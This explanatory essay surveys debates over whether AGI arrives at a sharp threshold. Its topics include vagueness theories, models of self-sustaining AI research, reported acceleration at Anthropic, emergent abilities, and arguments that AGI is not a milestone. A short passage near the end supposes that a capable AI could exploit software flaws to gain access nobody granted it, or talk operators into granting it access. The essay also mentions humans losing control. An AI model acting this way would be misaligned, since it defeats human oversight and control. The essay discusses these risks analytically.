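An hour is enough time for a person to take an exam, make a medical diagnosis or write a short article. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. METR later began to measure a related quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated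 success rate.

Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for humans. Developers also find it harder to train models on long tasks, which use more computing power and produce data more slowly. The scale also extends to groups of people. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

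Ngo's definition still contains two cut-offs, since the system has to beat "most" experts on "most" tasks. He doubts that the exact choice of experts matters much. The choice of tasks matters more, as Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, showed in the comments. A leading string theorist can answer a hard question in one second, but only because of many years of study. Byrnes suggested that the human should start with only the knowledge that is widely available on the internet. Ngo replied that questions about one expert's private research would be an unfair test. He argued that spending a month doing that research should count as a one-month task.

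Byrnes also objected that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. He expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, but doubted that language models would ever spend a month working out the principles of a new kind of laser sensor, as he had once done. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but he expected them to become possible closer together in time than people who didn't use his scale would think. If Byrnes is right, a system could be a one-month AGI on one list of tasks and a one-hour AGI on another.

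### The heap paradox

The long row of systems raises a version of a puzzle that ancient writers attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

The same argument works for AGI. Suppose there are exactly 10,000 cognitive tasks. A system that can't do any of them is not AGI, and learning one more task never turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is. So a system that can do all 10,000 is not AGI either, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

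Some of them say that truth comes in degrees. On this view, the statement "this system is AGI" is completely false for a system that can't do any of the tasks and completely true for one that can do them all. If its truth rises evenly in between, each new task adds 0.0001. In one standard version of the theory, the claim that learning one more task makes no difference is then 0.9999 true. Each step of the argument is nearly true, but over 10,000 steps the small errors add up to 1.

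Treating truth as a matter of degree explains why the argument seems convincing, and it suits people who describe a system as partly AGI. But it requires exact numbers that nobody can justify. It is hard to say what would make a statement 0.80 true rather than 0.79, and there must still be a precise point at which the statement stops being completely false.

Timothy Williamson defends a different answer, epistemicism, in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. He holds that a sharp line exists but nobody can know where it is. A system might become AGI when it learns its 7,316th task, for example, and the claim that one more task never matters would be false at that step. Williamson thinks the way people use a word determines where its line is. Tiny changes in use would move the line without anyone noticing, so a person who guessed the right place would only be lucky.

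This answer preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. It is harder to accept for AGI than for heaps, because companies define AGI differently, sometimes deliberately, whereas English speakers use "heap" in much the same way. If the companies' usage does fix sharp lines, it probably fixes a different one for each definition.

Kit Fine gave a third answer in 1975. He held that a vague term has many acceptable cutoffs, and that a statement using the term is true if it holds for all of them, false if it fails for all of them, and otherwise neither. A chess computer fails every reasonable definition of AGI, so it is false that it is AGI. If a system meets some reasonable definitions and fails others, the claim that it is AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker picks a definition.

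### 80% of the way and 80% sure

Suppose Anna says that a model is 0.8 of the way to AGI, and Ben says he is 80% sure that it is AGI. Anna is describing the model, which she thinks can do much of what AGI requires but not all of it. Ben thinks the model either is AGI or isn't, and his 80% describes his own uncertainty about which.

The two figures can be far apart for the same model. For example, someone can accept GPT-5's score of 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and still have a credence close to 0 that it is AGI. The figures also follow different rules. Ben must give a credence of 0 to the statement that the model both is and is not AGI. If Anna's figure is a degree of truth, a common rule gives that statement the lower of the values of its two parts, which here is 0.2.

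New test results can change Ben's credence substantially. Suppose a model that is AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model that isn't would pass it 20% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, gives

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.95

Ben should now be 95% sure. If the model fails, his credence should drop to 20%. After enough good tests, he will probably end up close to 0% or 100%.

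More data affects Anna's figure differently. Suppose she gave the model 100 randomly chosen tasks and it did 80 of them. Testing it on more tasks would narrow her error bar, and might move her estimate if the first sample was unrepresentative. But if the model can do 80% of the tasks on her list, her estimate will stay near 0.8 rather than move towards 0 or 1. The degree itself changes only if somebody improves the model or changes the list.

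More data can therefore change a credence or correct an estimate of a degree, but it can't change the degree itself. If Ben accepted Williamson's view and already knew everything the model could do, he could still be only 80% sure that it was AGI, because he would be unsure where the line is. More tests of the model couldn't change that credence either.

The difference between probability and degree matters to an employer. If there is an 80% chance that a model can do a whole job, an employer who relies on it risks complete failure. If the model can certainly do 80% of the job, the employer knows that someone else has to do the rest.

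### Many lines, or a natural one

Dividing AGI into levels replaces one threshold with several. Morris and colleagues have to say where each of their levels begins, and levels that also cover separate abilities need even more thresholds. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores systems on families of abilities such as reasoning, memory and tool use, taking the worst result in each family. It defines each level by "level gates", the minimum scores a system must reach in each family. With five families and four levels, there would be 20 thresholds to justify.

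Supporters of levels can reply that each mistake matters less. If an examiner is slightly too strict, a borderline student loses one grade, but would fail if the exam were pass-or-fail. This reply works as long as the consequences also come in steps, but it doesn't help with a law or contract that takes effect only when AGI exists.

A forecast also has to be about a particular point on the scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's scale runs from minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, through full AGI to superintelligence. His 50% estimate for 2028 applies only to minimal AGI. He expects full AGI, which would be capable of achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

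Todd accepts that breadth and ability are both continuous and that any cut-off is arbitrary. But he thinks the human level is a natural place for one. An AI with a narrower range than humans remains a tool that makes people more productive. One that can do almost everything a human can could work independently, so it would be more like an addition to the workforce. Todd thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth, or to humans losing control of their future.

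Arithmetic supports him. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in some job, instantly and for free, and people do the rest. Each person can then produce 1/(1−s) times as much as before. That is twice as much when AI does half the work, 10 times as much at 90% and 100 times as much at 99%. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because production doesn't depend on the number of people. Although the share rises smoothly, the last step has a different kind of effect from the earlier ones.

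However, the same arithmetic shows that enormous changes can come before AI reaches the human level. Production per person increases tenfold between 90% and 99% automation. Different jobs would also reach 100% at different times, so AI could replace workers in one occupation while it was still a tool in another. Todd thinks that AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that fully general AI might follow soon afterwards. He recommends naming specific abilities, such as automating AI research, instead of talking about AGI. His argument therefore supports a natural threshold for each kind of work, and there would be a single threshold for AGI only if AI reached all of these at about the same time.

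## The view that general intelligence begins with a real jump

Todd's argument gives each kind of work its own natural threshold. Other people think general intelligence has a single one, because something changes there that doesn't change anywhere else on the scale. They can accept that every part of an AI system improves gradually, just as water warms gradually before it reaches a boiling point that nobody chose. In one version of this view, the change happens inside the system, which becomes able to deal with any subject. In the other, it happens in AI research, which begins to speed itself up without further outside help.

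### Generality as a yes-or-no property

The model for the first version comes from computing. A pocket calculator can perform only the operations built into it. But a machine can run any program, given enough time and memory, if it can read and write to its memory and choose its next instruction based on what is stored there. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing-complete, a property that a machine either has or lacks. A slow Turing-complete computer can compute anything that a much faster one can.

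*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to minds and predicts "a sharp discontinuity in capabilities once we get to AGI". It attributes the same view to several researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In the comments, its author says that a universally capable system needs both a mechanism that can construct any mathematical object it might need to describe a new environment and an algorithm that can plan with any such object. A system with only the mechanism could build a model of an unfamiliar field but couldn't act on it.

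Until a system has both, it needs trial and error or more training to cope with each new field. Once it has both, it can keep building new concepts from ones it made itself, without waiting for outside correction. The essayist expects this to be much faster than learning from experiments. As evidence that humans have the property, the essayist points out that people can work out how any animal achieves what it does, and that nobody has found anything in the universe that humans can't model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who came across a process beyond human understanding would probably take it for noise or an unsolved problem.

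Turing-completeness is also very common. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is Turing-complete and has no intelligence. The argument therefore depends on the planning algorithm, and it is much less clear that planning is all or nothing. A system might use a new model well in some cases and badly in others. One reader agreed that universality is binary but still expected no jump, because the traits that produce it would grow continuously. One such trait is how general a system's learned rules of thumb are. This reader thought current language models might already be universal.

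Another difficulty is that few humans could found a science, though the essayist believes that nearly all of them have the property. A system that acquired it might therefore be no more capable than an ordinary person, or less. The essayist replies that brain size limits humans, and that developers would probably train an AI past the human level before noticing that it had the property.

People might not notice the jump because general intelligence is hard to test for. Suppose researchers trained a system on everything people knew up to a certain date, then checked whether it could make the discoveries of the following years. If the period were short, the system might succeed by combining known ideas from distant fields, which no single person has mastered. If it ran from 1940 to 2020, almost every human would fail too. A more promising test would remove a whole field from the training data,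 such as the theory of how much computation problems require, and give the system the problems that led people to invent it. Without such a test, the threshold could exist but not help anyone decide whether a particular system is AGI.

### Language as the crossing point

Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to several years ago, also thinks there was a definite threshold. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task sounds narrow. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities.

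People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which suggests that language and reasoning are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between the two, so the set of things people can ask of them becomes open-ended.

However, a system that accepts any request may still fail at many of them. GPT-4 would attempt almost anything in 2023, but scored 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

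If Agüera y Arcas is right about when general intelligence arrived, it came without the sharp rise in ability that the LessWrong essayist expects. Early language models were clumsy, and their successors improved over several years. Anyone who still expects a jump has to explain what decisive property those early models lacked.

### When AI research sustains itself

The second version doesn't depend on what happens inside a model. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress, and the better AI that results helps them make r further units that they would not otherwise have made. Those units lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

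1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the original unit grows to a total of 2 units, at 0.9 to 10 and at 0.99 to 100. At r = 1 the total has no limit, because every round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. So even if r rises smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, the effects of an improvement go from dying away to growing. An epidemic has the same kind of threshold, since it spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

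Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives such a number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the amount by which a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Suppose a unit of progress could make research 12% more productive, three quarters of that gain reaches the next model, and the next unit is 10% harder. Then R is 0.12 × 0.75 / 0.10 = 0.9. If the laboratory reviews its experiments faster and raises the share to 90%, R rises to 1.08 and crosses the threshold, even though the laboratory is still using the same model.

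This threshold therefore applies to the whole research process, including the people in it, and needn't coincide with any particular level of ability. In his simulations, Burtsev marks AGI as a separate line, at a point he chose himself. Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If each of two laboratories has a value of 0.8 from its own work and gains 0.3 from the other's, their combined value is 1.1.

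R could rise above 1 without anyone noticing, because just above 1 the extra progress grows so slowly that observers might mistake it for ordinary improvement. The time it takes to develop each new model also limits how fast the extra progress can grow. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, it can double no faster than about every 1.9 years, however much computing power a company buys. If research becomes harder quickly enough, R falls below 1 again and the acceleration ends. Rapid progress doesn't prove that R has passed 1, because more money and staff can speed up research without changing R.

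### Estimates for 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar threshold through economics and try to estimate how near it is. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining results from many AI tests into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

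- **The return on research effort.** They put this at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability) have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of ability on research effort.** This is the proportional gain in effort from one more ECI point, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They estimate this at 6.5, which works out at about 15 ECI points for a tenfold gain in efficiency.

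The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This makes the product about 0.56, so if we use it as r, each unit of progress eventually becomes about 2.3 units.

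The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, and a twofold gain would halve the product to 0.28. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, which would raise the product to about 1.2, above the threshold, with the other inputs unchanged. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the return to each point to be rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

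Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to AGI. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, making that process free would only double overall efficiency, because the other half of the cost would remain. AI may also become much better at work that computers can check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at less orderly work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

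Other feedback loops could have the opposite effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which higher economic output funds more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely, so the result means growth becomes extremely fast before the simulation's assumptions fail.

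### What a doubled pace shows

Anthropic's safety policy uses a different threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, for the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

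That judgement did not last long. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings in November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

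On 10 November Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

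The pace of progress can double without r reaching 1. If r rises from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, each unit of progress from other sources becomes two, so progress runs at twice its former speed but doesn't keep accelerating. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR's overall best guess was a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. If AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast and the pace has settled, r is about 0.44.

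But the pace may not have settled. If r were already above 1, progress would reach twice its old speed and keep accelerating, and a single measurement could not distinguish this from a steady doubled pace. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort doubled between two models less than about five ECI points apart, it would have grown by more than the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues require. However, the staff were only estimating their own productivity, and computing power also limits how much research they can do.

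Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster.

### Emergent abilities

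One reason to think AGI might arrive with a jump is that other abilities appear to have done so. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then improved sharply.

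Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the apparent jumps to the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave no credit unless every digit was right. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same models improved gradually. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough. Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in their paper but doubted that it explained every case.

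Later work supports part of each position, showing that a sharp change in what a system gets right can be real and still have a gradual cause. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under gradual scoring rules. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inside of a small network that seemed to learn a kind of addition all at once. They found that the mechanism responsible had been growing for some time before the test score jumped.

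### A smooth index and a sudden score

The best ECI score has risen faster in recent years but has not jumped. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 analysis put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a gain slightly above that trend.

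The blogger Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a chart of only Anthropic's public models could look like a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding the unreleased models makes the whole line steeper instead.

Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% about 14 months later, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two results, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But this can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original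 Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

Steady progress and sudden success fit together if a task has many steps and a system has to get all of them right. For a task of 50 steps:

| Success on each step | Failures per 100 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 8% |
| 98% | 2 | 36% |
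| 99% | 1 | 61% |

Raising the success rate on each step by nine percentage points turns almost certain failure into a better-than-even chance of success. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. If a system that gets 90% of steps right learns to find and fix four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 98% on each step and from 0.5% to 36% on the whole task.

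The same arithmetic makes the rise on FrontierMath less mysterious, but the rise is still very fast. If every Tier 4 problem took 50 steps, a score of 5% would correspond to 94.2% success on each step, and a score of 97.6% would correspond to 99.95%. The failure rate per step would have fallen about 120-fold, halving roughly every two months. Real problems vary in length and difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the improvement can still be large after accounting for all-or-nothing scoring.

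All-or-nothing results are not always misleading. A client who needs a complete and correct proof cannot use one with a fatal gap, so for that client the leap from 8% to 61% is real. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a leap might have been predictable, which is a separate question from whether it is real.

### The case against expecting a discontinuity

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the history of technology. The group calls an advance a discontinuity if it takes some measure of progress well above its previous trend, and gives its size as the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than ten years seem to be rare, and the group had verified only about five on measures that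 people cared about. It therefore wants a specific reason to expect one from AGI, and finds the usual reasons unconvincing.

One argument for a jump is that humans achieved far more than their close relatives after a short period of evolution. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are now good at, and that language may have mattered more than individual intelligence because it let groups share what they learned. Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, but people have invented many simple things without causing a large jump. A company could also run a vast number of copies of the first AGI, but as with any new software, each copy would replace a program that was only slightly worse.

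A stronger argument for a jump is that a system's skills are uneven. To replace a person, it must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough to use everywhere might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once, because they can use the technology alongside the worker first.

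The best reply to the whole case is that almost all the technologies in that history depended on human researchers to improve them, whereas AI increasingly does some of the research itself. AI Impacts considered this reply and objected that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate. It added that it would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues suggests such growth under its assumptions, while the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop was still too weak for that. The low historical rate of jumps is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the matter now that researchers can begin to measure the loop.

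The acceleration at Anthropic, two years of progress in one, is still small by the standard of AI Impacts, because it adds only one year of progress beyond the old trend, far short of ten. The group also notes that a feedback loop doesn't strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity from outside.

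### Telling a jump in ability from a jump in score

A real jump in ability should still appear when the scoring rule changes. To check, testers can re-mark the same answers with partial credit or measure success on each step. If the sudden rise becomes gradual, the scoring produced the jump. Testers should also use the same problems before and after the apparent jump, which did not happen with FrontierMath.

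A jump in general ability should also appear at about the same time on tests that have little in common. It would therefore show up on the ECI, even though a leap on only one of the index's many tests might not. For example, a model that scored 30 points higher on the ECI than the best model of a month earlier would represent about two years of progress at the recent rate.

Steady progress can also look like a series of jumps because companies release models months apart and keep some of their strongest ones private. Developers could avoid this by testing many versions of one model as it trains. They could also give an older model extra training on the task or a better harness. If the older model then succeeds, the new model did not gain the ability suddenly, even if it was the first to show it without help.

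The evidence for self-sustaining research would be progress that kept getting faster over several generations of models while staff, data and computing power stayed the same. A leap between two models would not be enough, nor would a pace that doubled and then held steady. No AI company holds these inputs constant, so researchers have to estimate how much of any speed-up came from changes in them.

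## The view that AGI is not a milestone

A sharp rise in a system's ability may not change much outside the laboratory, at least for some time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor think this gap makes AGI the wrong thing to watch for. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability has special significance, that nothing would suddenly happen when a system reached whichever level people chose to call AGI, and that nobody could recognise AGI at the time. On this view, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

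### The contrast with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the arrival of AGI to be as obvious as the explosion of the first atomic bomb, or to change the world as fast, though many people expect both. The bomb worked well as a milestone for the Manhattan Project, which built it. Nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and its use had immediate effects, helping to bring a quick end to the Second World War.

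As evidence that AGI won't be obvious, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the reaction to o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and the commentator Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI". Others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people had different kinds of work in mind. A model can be very useful where mistakes do little harm, even if it can't work alone when the stakes are high.

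They also imagine a much better version of o3 that can find any page on the internet and run any code it needs. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat every human. It would arguably satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs.

### From capability to effects

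Technologies change an economy only as people adopt them, a process that economists call diffusion. Diffusion took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades.

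Their longer paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They don't mean its effects will be small. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. The relevant disagreement is about speed, and Narayanan told Mounk he still expected the effects to take decades.

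If this view is right, a race between countries to build AGI makes little sense. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. A lead of that size matters little if the benefits take decades to spread, and a country that adopts AI well could gain more than the country that invents it.

Some people regard AGI as a milestone because they fear humans could lose control at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, is different from power, the ability to change the environment. Proving an unsolved theorem takes capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also takes permission, which people can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI can remain a tool under human oversight however capable it becomes.

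The distinction between capability and power is clear for a model that only answers questions, but some capabilities are also ways of gaining power. A system that is good at finding software flaws could use them to get access that nobody gave it, and a very persuasive one could talk an operator into giving it access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives and regulation to keep oversight in place. If they are wrong, a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous even though nobody chose to give it power.

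### Identifying AGI in retrospect

Narayanan and Kapoor find the definition in OpenAI's charter potentially very useful because it concerns effects on paid work, but they don't think anyone could test it in a laboratory. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people, as Narayanan and Kapoor think society should. Other definitions depend on inner workings that are hard to observe, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect. Test scores are easy to observe, but developers can raise them without making their systems more useful.

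Under the definition that best captures why people care about AGI, whether a system qualifies depends on what people do with it after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a judgement that a system is AGI "can only meaningfully be made retrospectively".

Even in retrospect, it may be hard to date the arrival of AGI. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described the history of self-driving cars in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986, and a Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. More than a decade later, he still considered the technology nowhere near finished, because there were few cars and people were helping them remotely. Someone could reasonably say that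 self-driving cars arrived in 1986, that they arrived in about 2014, or that they have yet to arrive.

### Growth without a visible break

Karpathy expects AI to spread so gradually that it will not show up as a break in economic growth. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, and couldn't find it. Each spread slowly, and growth stayed at roughly 2% a year. He thinks AI will follow the same pattern. In call centres, for instance, it might handle 80% of the work and pass the other 20% to people who each supervise several AI systems.

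AI's effect on annual growth depends heavily on how fast it is adopted. Karpathy guesses that 10–20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. By the formula behind Todd's argument, AI that did 20% of all work for free would let people produce 1.25 times as much. That gain would add about three quarters of a percentage point to annual growth if spread over 30 years, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but an obvious increase of nearly 8 points if spread over three.

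But this calculation leaves out anything AI might invent, and Patel expects it to invent a great deal. He argued that true AGI would differ from earlier technologies because it would be labour itself, as if the world gained billions of skilled people who could start companies and work out for themselves how to fit into the economy. Economic growth had already risen from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, and he thought it might reach 20%. An economy growing at 20% a year doubles in less than four years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

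Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent, though he said he was willing to be convinced. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution had no single decisive moment either. Someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found one key invention, yet economic growth became much faster. Smooth progress can therefore lead to a very different economy, so Karpathy needs more than the absence of a sudden event to show that growth will stay at 2%.

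*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a response on LessWrong, complains that Karpathy is partly denying the premise of AGI. This is fair, since he told Patel that AI would do some things and fail at others, and that he didn't expect a "fully general human in a box". His forecast is mainly about what developers will build, and less about what would happen if they built the system Patel has in mind.

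### Generality relative to a set of tasks

There is also a mathematical argument against treating AGI as a single milestone. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, much as "this town is nearer" is incomplete until someone says nearer to what. A complete claim has to specify the family of tasks, their distribution, a measure of performance and a budget for resources such as computing power and time. Majumdar then sets nine conditions that the system must meet, including learning from earlier tasks and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The simplest is breadth:

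P(performance on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail.

Suppose an AI office assistant has the required breadth if it fails at most 5% of its tasks, and it fails only those that depend on something a colleague told it the week before. If those tasks are 2% of its work, it meets the requirement. If the office reorganises and they rise to 6%, it no longer does, although the assistant hasn't changed.

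Majumdar's theorem generalises this example. If a system fails even one task in the family, then under some distribution close to the original it lacks breadth and so is not AGI. Moving slightly more than δ of the total weight onto the failed task produces such a distribution.

He says an arbitrarily small change is enough, but his proof doesn't show that. The office assistant already fails 2% of its work, so it would lose its breadth only if the tasks it fails grew by more than 3 percentage points as a share of its work. An assistant that never failed in its usual work could withstand a shift of up to 5 points. Only a system already at its limit would lose its breadth after a tiny change. A companion theorem about robustness contains a plain error, because its proof treats any failures as too many even when the definition allows some.

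The main theorem assumes that the system fails somewhere, which is a safe assumption for any real system or person. Letting someone choose the new distribution freely is less realistic, since no office suddenly switches to doing only the one task its assistant can't do. But moderate shifts are common, because companies change what they do and scammers look for requests that a system handles badly.

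Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, to argue that no program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This matters little in practice because his definition limits running time, while Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. Testers can give a real system a finite list of tasks and count how many it passes.

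He concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a category error, but his argument applies only when the forecaster leaves the tasks and standards unstated. Once someone specifies them, the nine conditions form a threshold, and the date when a system first meets those conditions is an ordinary fact. The theorem rules out a line that holds for every set of tasks, but not a line for one published set, such as the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

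### Three replies

A threshold can exist even if crossing it has no effect. A country's population passes 100 million on a particular day, for example, but daily life doesn't change. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI will have no immediate impact is a prediction about the economy. If it is correct, the threshold may not be worth watching for, but a system could still cross it, and could even gain some decisive new ability in doing so.

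Dating AGI in retrospect also seems to imply that something happened at the time. Economists often identify the start of a recession months later, but the recession was already real before they were sure of it. If historians in 2060 decide that a model from 2030 was the first AGI, presumably it was AGI in 2030.

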